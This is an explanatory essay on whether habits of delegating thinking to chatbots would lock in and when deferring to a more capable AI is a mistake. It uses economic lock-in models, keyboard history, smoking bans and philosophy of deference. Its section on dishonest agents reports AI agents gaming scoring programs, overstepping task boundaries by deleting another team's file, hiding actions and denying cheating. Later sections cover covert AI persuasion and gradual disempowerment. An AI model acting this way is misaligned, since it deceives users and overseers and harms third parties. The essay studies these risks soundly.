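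Users might then leave much of the stopping to the system. Claude Code already pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users could get used to leaving it alone until it asks. That is reasonable if the system can tell when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Someone who checks its work only when it asks a question would not notice when it should have asked but didn't.

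## Would early habits lock in, or would people drop them?

Early habits are most likely to lock in where each person's choice depends on everyone else's, as it often does in offices and schools. A private habit can persist after the reasons for it are gone, but a person can drop it without anyone else's agreement. Economists have debated for decades how such dependence works, mostly using keyboards and railways as examples.

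### How a small lead can decide the outcome

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before anyone has made a rule about which side to drive on. Once slightly more drivers keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so others follow until everyone does it. The winning side need not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted which side would win. After everyone has settled on a side, paying a few drivers to switch would not change which side the island drives on.

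Arthur's model has two competing technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), whose numbers Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, a person's preferred technology is worth 10 points at the start and the other is worth 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. The table shows the values for someone who prefers B.

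| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 60 | 30 | 14 | 13 | A |

Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its popularity outweighs the 2-point preference, and even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next, like a running score of coin tosses. On average, it takes about 440 arrivals for one side to get far enough ahead. If A gets an early lead of 10, its chance of winning is about 74 percent.

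People can also end up with the worse option. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 points to everyone and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

Popularity doesn't always lock a technology in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of popularity level off.

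### Delegation as a competing technology

Suppose A is delegating and B is working things through. The dental manager prefers working things through, by 2 points. But each nearby practice that delegates makes delegating slightly more worthwhile for her, because patients come to expect quick replies and software makers add features for approving drafts. Once the delegating practices outnumber the others by more than 20, she delegates too, even though she still prefers working things through.

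Several parts of Arthur's model have no clear counterpart here. Nobody has measured how much more valuable delegation becomes to one office when another delegates, and it could become less valuable. If every practice sends AI-written replies, patients may notice and appreciate a personal one. Arthur's adopters choose once and can't go back, whereas the manager chooses again with every email and can delegate some replies and write others on the same day. Companies also own the chatbots and can change their prices and defaults, whereas the technologies in the model have no owner.

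The model also leaves out improvements that don't come from popularity, such as the arrival of a far more capable system. Suppose working things through has won and leads by 50 adopters, which is worth 5 points. A new system that adds 2 points to delegation would change nobody's choice, but one that adds 8 points would change everyone's. If the lead were 200 adopters, even 8 points would make no difference. So a habit of working things through would survive only if the benefits of doing what others do outweighed the new system's advantage. If delegation had the early lead, a better system would strengthen that lead by making delegation more attractive.

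### The keyboard that typists kept

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the inventor Christopher Sholes, whose typewriter jammed when its type bars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Rival machines later avoided the problem, and some had a more sensible layout. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY as its standard.

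David's explanation is touch typing, which was suited to Remington's QWERTY machines from its start in the late 1880s. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. As more people learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave the next typist more reason to learn it. Manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys but typists could not easily retrain, so it paid to adapt machines "to the habits of men", as David puts it, though more and more typists were women.

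David also thought QWERTY was the wrong choice. The evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a rival layout patented by August Dvorak. In those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they write that the Navy report measured the QWERTY typists' progress differently from the Dvorak typists', which cut the QWERTY group's apparent improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who stood to profit from the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

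A later government study found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue more generally that a costly mistake gives someone a chance to profit by correcting it. If another keyboard had been much faster, a manufacturer could have offered typing courses with its machines and won the market. A mistake that lasts is therefore probably small, or would cost more to correct than to live with.

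Puffert agrees that retraining typists would not have been worth the cost, but thinks QWERTY is still somewhat less efficient than the alternatives. Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's argument about who taught typing. They showed that manufacturers could have offered lessons, but not that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over.

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of a costly mistake that lasted. By one estimate, replacing them and the equipment built around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, so they would have had to pay for new ones while the railways got the savings, which would have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. The profit motive therefore wasn't enough to bring about the change, and Britain replaced the wagons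 only after nationalising both the railways and the mines.

Thinking skills could have the same problem. If the dental manager's employer pays to keep her good at difficult letters, she can take that skill to a competitor. David notes that the same risk gave firms little reason to teach typing. She could pay for the practice herself, but only if she noticed she was getting worse.

But chatbot users have less need to share the same habits than typists did. A typist needs the keys to be where she learned to find them, while the same chatbot can write one person's email and criticise another's draft. Because products can accommodate many habits at once, individuals can more easily keep their own.

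### When a chatbot repeats its users' beliefs

Lock-in could also affect what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from those people again. Suppose 100 dental managers suspect that patients like formal letters. A chatbot learns this from them and recommends formal letters. Each manager treats the recommendation as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, even though nobody has asked a patient. The next version of the chatbot then learns from their stronger opinions.

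In their mathematical model, people and an AI estimate an unknown quantity from imperfect measurements. One number describes how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and another how much weight each person gives the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

In Qiu and colleagues' model, a group of 100 people fails to find the truth if their trust in the AI and its trust in them are both just slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If trust is low enough, the group finds the truth. The researchers add that large groups aren't certain to fail, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

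They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people debating topics from Reddit. The simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which could see all their opinions. On all four topics, initially varied views ended up bunched near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so there was little to stop the loop.

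Data from real users gave mixed results. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. At each of three switches to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downward.

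The result was weaker when the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. All six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not among them. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why variety dropped. They also name forces that could break the loop, such as people checking facts and models learning from sources other than human opinion.

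A narrower range of ideas doesn't show that people have delegated more of their thinking, so the study offers mostly an analogy for delegation. Users' approval of finished answers could similarly feed back into training, though the test of Anthropic's preference model found little evidence of this.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people slowly lose control to AI include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, and some organise against it. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023.

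People usually need a grievance before they resist a technology, though, and delegating tasks to a chatbot may not give them one. The textile workers feared for their living, while someone who has a chatbot write an email in seconds sees no loss. When ChatGPT users protested over GPT-4o, they wanted their old habits back. Jedlička also accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. Organised resistance therefore seems more likely to change how employers use AI than how people use chatbots at home.

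Jedlička still allows for some lock-in. Developers' early choices about training data and rules could leave "foundational imprints" on later systems, and users would have little say in these. But Europe, China and the United States have different institutions, so the whole world is less likely to end up with the same pattern.

### Why smoking in pubs ended

Some norms that look permanent disappear within months. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004. In surveys of Irish smokers before the law and eight or nine months after it, reports of smoking in pubs fell from 98 to 5 percent, and support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 percent.

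In New Zealand, support among bar managers rose from 44 to 61 percent in the six months around a similar law, according to ASPIRE Aotearoa (2021). In both countries, many people approved of the change only after living with it.

Crooked Timber's *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009) suggests that the old norm of tolerating smoke was more fragile than it looked. Many people may have disliked the smoke but assumed they had to accept it, until the law made it easier to object. The author has only anecdotes for this, but says the state could not have enforced such a ban alone.

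Norms about delegation could be fragile in the same way. People often hide how much they use AI, so many people in an office could dislike the pressure to answer quickly, each believing they are the only one.

Schools have reversed the norm of letting pupils use phones. France banned phone use in primary and middle schools in 2018, and many other places have since brought in similar rules. The table compares these reversals with practices that lasted.

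| Practice | Was the harm easy to see? | Was there a cheap alternative? | Could someone make a rule? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in Irish pubs | Yes | Yes, smoking outside | Yes, the government | Almost ended within a year |
| Phones in school | Partly; distraction is visible, but the effect on learning is disputed | Yes, putting them away | Yes, schools and governments | Widely restricted |
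| Britain's small coal wagons | Yes, to the railways | No, most had to change together | Not without changing who owned and controlled the wagons | Replaced after nationalisation |
| Spain's separate railway gauge | Yes | No, about $5 billion to convert | Yes, the government | Still widespread when Puffert wrote |
| QWERTY | No, any loss is small | No, weeks of retraining | No single body | Still standard |

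Visible harm and a body able to make rules were not enough in Spain, so the cost of the alternative seems to matter a lot. But five cases can't establish this, especially since we already know how each one turned out.

A manager who delegates her emails to AI can easily stop at first, since she can write one herself in ten minutes. Stopping becomes harder if she loses the skill, or if her employer cuts staff on the assumption that AI will write the emails. Schools and employers can make rules about delegation, but nobody can make one for a message she sends her sister. The harm from delegation is also much harder to notice than smoke.

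Some alternatives are practical only if everyone adopts them together. Puffert describes farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because chemicals drift over from neighbouring fields. A practice manager who wants a day to think about each reply has a similar problem if every other practice answers within the hour.

### Fast habits and slow institutions

The processes in the conjecture run at very different speeds:

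| What changes | Typical time |
|---|---|
| How someone words requests | About five conversations |
| A simple daily habit | About two months, with wide variation |
| The version of a model | Three to seven months, for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and early 2024 |
| A social norm | Months after a law, but often years or decades |
| A child's schooling | About 13 years |

The norm that people should smoke outdoors took hold quickly in Irish pubs, within a year of the smoking ban. It spread more slowly in the United States, where surveys described by UC San Diego found that support for smoke-free places grew steadily over 30 years.

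These times can support the view that early habits will last. Someone can form a habit in two months and still have it when the next model arrives, so people come to each new system with a routine. Schools and professions change even more slowly. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in about 2039, and rules written for today's chatbots could shape much of that education.

The same timescales can also support the view that people would drop early habits. If a habit takes two months to form, people can probably replace it in a few months when they have a reason to. A norm that takes five years to settle would have to last through many changes of model, and people can't agree on how to treat a product that keeps changing into something different.

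Early habits are more likely to lock in for institutions than for individuals. The manager can change how she writes emails within a summer. A school system that has stopped teaching essay writing would have to retrain its teachers, and the pupils who missed those lessons would already have left.

Many education policies on AI are still provisional, so they have not yet locked in. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 policy documents and found that 32 were interim guidance, drafts or under review.

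### Acting before the effects are known

Waiting for better evidence could also be a mistake, because by then change may be difficult. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book on the control of technology. People can easily change a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily.

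*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could still easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, those changes were difficult to make.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI. Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the internet did, so harmful uses could become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. However, *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues that generative AI's defaults "are not yet infrastructure", which would mean people can still change them fairly easily.

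Societies can sometimes overcome this dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial countries have greatly reduced pollution and made flying very safe, even though they often acted late. But it finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology has broad and poorly defined uses. Everyday delegation to chatbots fits both descriptions.

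*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He proposed favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. For example, a dental chain could let its managers delegate routine emails for six months while keeping the staff who know how to handle complaints. If the replies got worse, the chain could return to its old arrangement, which it could not do if it had dismissed those staff in the first month.

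Croy objects that keeping options open costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the chain will have paid experienced staff for nothing. Croy's more modest rule is to develop several approaches at once and make sure at least some are easy to reverse. The chain could let most of its practices delegate and ask two or three to keep writing their own replies. It would then still have people with the skill, and a way to find out whether it was worth keeping.

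## Would it be a mistake to defer to a system that knows more?

On questions of fact, people usually do better by deferring to a system that is right more often than they are. Deferring can be a mistake when the user knows something the system doesn't, when the system is dishonest, or when the question is about what the user values. Someone who defers on everything may lose the ability to recognise these exceptions.

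### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the dental manager answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an insurer will pay for a treatment, and gets 70 percent right, while an AI gets 95 percent of them right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is just as accurate on the questions she gets wrong as on the others.

She is right and the AI is wrong on 0.70 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 35 questions. The AI is right and she is wrong on 0.30 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 285. She is therefore right on about 11 percent of the 320 questions where they disagree. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, her share falls to about 2 percent.

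| Out of 1,000 questions | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 693 |
| Only the AI right | 285 | 297 |
| Only the manager right | 35 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Manager's share of the disagreements | 35 of 320 (11%) | 7 of 304 (2%) |

If she always defers to the weaker AI, she gets 950 answers right, compared with 700 if she always trusts herself. Shaw and Nave, whose experiments showed how readily people accept a chatbot's errors, agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

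The result changes little if her errors and the AI's are not independent. Even if she were right on every question the AI got wrong, she would be right in only 50 of 350 disagreements, or 14 percent. If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, she would be right in fewer than 35. Overruling the AI helps only on particular kinds of question where she is more reliable than it is.

Working out her own answer first can still help, even if she never overrules the AI. She disagrees with the 95 percent AI on 35 of its 50 errors, so the answers they disagree on are the ones to check with an accountant or a second system. With the 99 percent AI, she would have to check 304 disagreements to find seven errors, which may not be worth her time.

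### Knowing which questions to keep

She can know more than the AI about some questions even though her average is lower. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern her own patients and staff, and she gets 95 of these right while the AI gets 70. On the other 900, she gets 605 right and the AI gets 880, so the overall scores are still 70 and 95 percent. If she decides the 100 herself and defers on the rest, she gets 975 right, compared with 950 if she defers on everything. That halves the errors, from 50 to 25.

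This works only if she can tell which 100 to keep. If she keeps 100 at random, she gets about 925 right, which is worse than deferring on everything. Even if half of those she keeps are about her own practice, she gets only about 947 right.

Shaw and Nave's work gives mixed evidence on whether people can sort questions in this way. In their third experiment, people were more often right when they felt more confident. But they were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. Shaw and Nave warn that users "may not know when or why they have deferred".

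Sorting may also get harder over time if she loses practice at recognising unusual cases. The AI could do some of the sorting for her if it reliably admitted when it didn't know.

### Guesses that look like knowledge

AI models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer a question instead of answering it wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and allows models to decline any question. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. For example, a model that answers 12 questions wrongly and declines eight has a rate of 60 percent.

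In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. If right and wrong answers carry equal weight, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent.

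For someone deciding whether to defer, this difference can matter as much as how much a system knows. Imagine two systems that each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 12 of the rest, and the second on only one. The first system's answers are right 87 percent of the time (80 of 92), and the second's are right 99 percent of the time (80 of 81). The manager could trust almost everything the second system told her and think for herself about the 19 questions it did not answer.

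A low rate isn't enough by itself, since a system can avoid wrong answers by rarely answering. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the next-lowest rate, at 8 percent. Artificial Analysis has also removed questions that became too easy, so the figures don't show how often models guess about everyday matters.

### Capable but not honest

The arithmetic so far assumes the AI's errors are accidental. An agent that cheats is more dangerous to defer to, because its work can look finished when it isn't.

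The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

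InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A habit of deferring to "the AI" would therefore be much riskier with some products than with others.

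Twenty-five scenarios can't establish how often an agent would cheat in a dental practice. But even if only the lowest rate applied there, an agent that did 50 tasks a day would cheat about twice in a five-day week.

Asking the agent may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

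A high average accuracy can also hide dishonesty on the questions that matter most. Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time and misleads its user only on the 1 percent of questions where her interests conflict with its maker's, such as whether to cancel her subscription. She should trust her own judgment on those questions, but she couldn't learn that from the system's overall record. None of these tests checked for that pattern.

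### Being convinced is weak evidence

An AI's argument can be persuasive without being accurate, so the manager could be misled by judging the AI's arguments instead of its record.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and measured how far their agreement with a policy moved on a scale from 0 to 100. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7.

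The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of what they heard that was inaccurate.

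When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, and 3,160 people who had used it for four weeks took part in the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so in passing, and only when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

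This covert campaign moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, though a small effect appeared on a finer scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to influence views on basic income. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up only two or three times per person on average. For 40 percent of the people with the covert chatbot, it never came up, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested economic topics on the home page. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. These participants' attitudes shifted about five times as much as views on basic income had in the covert campaign, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

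The main result is reassuring about people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails, but less so about people who habitually ask an AI what to decide, because they raise the subject themselves and want a recommendation. Velez and colleagues did not test whether these users are easier to steer.

### Questions with no answer key

Nobody has a list of correct answers to what the manager should write to her sister after a quarrel, so calling an AI 95 percent accurate on that question means nothing. Anthropic's data contain few conversations in which a chatbot's moral verdicts could severely displace the user's own. Philosophers disagree about whether such deference would be wrong even if the adviser were wiser than the user.

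Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people who take moral conclusions on trust may know them to be true without understanding why. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so can't explain why it is wrong or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. Hills thinks that acting well involves responding to the reasons oneself.

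David Enoch argued in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people bear the risk of our moral mistakes. If a citizen has a friend who is better at judging whether a war is just, she is more likely to support an unjust war if she relies on her own judgment than if she defers to the friend. Enoch thinks avoiding that risk can matter more than her own moral understanding. The argument would be stronger for deferring to an AI that judged better than any friend.

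To use Enoch's argument, though, the manager needs to know that the adviser is more reliable than she is. Sarah McGrath pointed out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but have no similarly independent way to check a moral expert. The manager could test an AI on moral questions she already feels sure about, but she would then be choosing her adviser using the same judgment it is supposed to improve.

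She can often separate the factual part of the question from the part that is hers to decide. A capable system might predict better than she can how her sister would react to an apology by text. But she has to decide whether keeping the peace matters more to her than being right, and a prediction can't settle that because she might look back happily on either choice.

### Is the chatbot part of the thinker?

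Some philosophers would question whether the manager is deferring at all. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of what he learns and looks up a museum's address in it when he wants to visit. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. By the same reasoning, a good chatbot could be part of the manager's thinking, and losing it would be more like losing an ability than an adviser.

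Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that people have always built tools into their thinking. Clark's examples include players of the board game Go, whose moves became more original after a computer beat the best humans. But Clark also wants people to learn when to trust these tools, so the theory doesn't justify accepting everything a chatbot produces.

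Otto wrote his notebook's entries himself, and they stay the same until he changes them, whereas a company writes the chatbot and can change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers also stress that Otto trusts his notebook automatically. The chatbot is less like a part of the manager's mind if she checks every answer, but checking none is what Shaw and Nave call surrender. They treat AI as a separate "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they consider it just as influential in today's decisions.

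A defender of the extended mind could answer that memory also changes without permission and often misleads, and that what matters is whether the person and the tool do well together. That is a fair reply about honest errors, but nobody makes money from the manager's memory, whereas a company might profit from a tool that misleads its user.

### Thinking for oneself

In 1784 Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?*, mocked people who relied on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. He blamed laziness and cowardice rather than a lack of intelligence. Modern defenders of intellectual autonomy argue that people should remain able to judge for themselves in matters that shape their lives, though they rarely expect anyone to check everything, since nobody can.

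Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger form of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if someone has good grounds to think an authority is more likely to be right than she is, she should let the authority's view replace her own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. The arithmetic supports this in simple cases. A manager who gives her own opinion some weight will sometimes overrule the AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and she will usually be wrong when she does.

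Jennifer Lackey objects, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), that a person who has set her own reasons aside can no longer notice abuse. If a trusted authority tells her to do something monstrous, she should be able to conclude that the authority is bad. This is a practical worry about AI as well as a philosophical one, because some AI agents cheat often.

Zagzebski can reply that people still use their own judgment to choose an authority and to decide whether to keep it. So both sides, at least on a phone system or an insurance question, need the manager to keep enough judgment to stop trusting the AI. But a person who has deferred for years may have had little practice at making that decision.

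### Sensible handovers that add up

A choice that improves each person's decisions can still make a group's decisions worse. Imagine that 101 practice managers vote on whether a new supplier is sound. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that the majority in such a vote is more reliable than any single voter. Here the majority would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. If all 101 instead follow the same AI, which is right 95 percent of the time, each manager becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 95 percent.

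Real managers read the same trade magazines and share many mistakes, so the loss would be smaller. Most decisions also never come to a vote, but shared errors still matter. If the AI recommends a supplier that then goes bankrupt, every practice that followed its advice is in trouble on the same day. Asking AI systems from different companies would help only partly, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

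Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a larger, collective harm in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need less human cooperation and so have less reason to respond to human wishes. On their account, this could happen even if no AI deceives anyone or seeks power.

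The process could reinforce itself, because companies that do well with few employees could use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make it easier to replace employees. Each handover might make sense for whoever makes it. A firm that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a voter who follows an AI's advice gives up almost nothing, since her one vote rarely decides an election. But if millions of voters follow the same advice, whoever shapes it has a great deal of power.

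Someone who favours deference can reply that people can delegate work without losing control. Shareholders let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. An honest AI could also give people more influence, for example by showing the dental manager how a draft law would affect her practice and helping her to object. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that, while better advice would inform her, it would give her no leverage over a government that no longer needs her taxes or her work.

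This account is a theory about institutions, and societies could respond with laws on ownership, voting and the use of AI in government. Personal habits play only a modest role, as in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would matter mainly in politics, where people used to forming their own views might be quicker to notice the change and oppose it.

### Which skills would still matter

If AI did nearly everything better, most people could let many skills go, as most people have let go of navigating by the stars. A few people would still need those skills in case the AI failed. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks. Hospitals and power companies would need some staff who could keep essential services running without AI.

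Everyone would still need to know what they wanted and explain it. An AI can compare phone systems, but the manager has to tell it whether she cares more about cost or about elderly patients reaching a person. People often discover such preferences only while working through a choice, so someone who never works through one may have little to tell the AI. People would also still need to get along. A better writer could improve the manager's message to her sister, but part of its value comes from the evening she spent thinking about what to say.

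A basic ability to judge whom to trust would matter to everyone too. Even a user who can't follow an AI's reasoning can ask who runs it, who has tested it and whether it admits when it doesn't know something. She also needs the habit of pausing before she does something she can't undo, such as giving an agent access to her bank account.

A much smaller group would need to test the systems in depth. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy AI than on the audiences. Independent testers, regulators, courts, journalists and others have to check those people's work. They could use AI, but they would need enough knowledge of their own to notice if several systems shared the same error.

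Such specialists usually learn by doing easier work first, and people hand that work over to AI soonest. A dental chain might need only two people who could handle a patient's threatening letter without AI, but it would have to keep giving them and their eventual successors ordinary complaints to answer.
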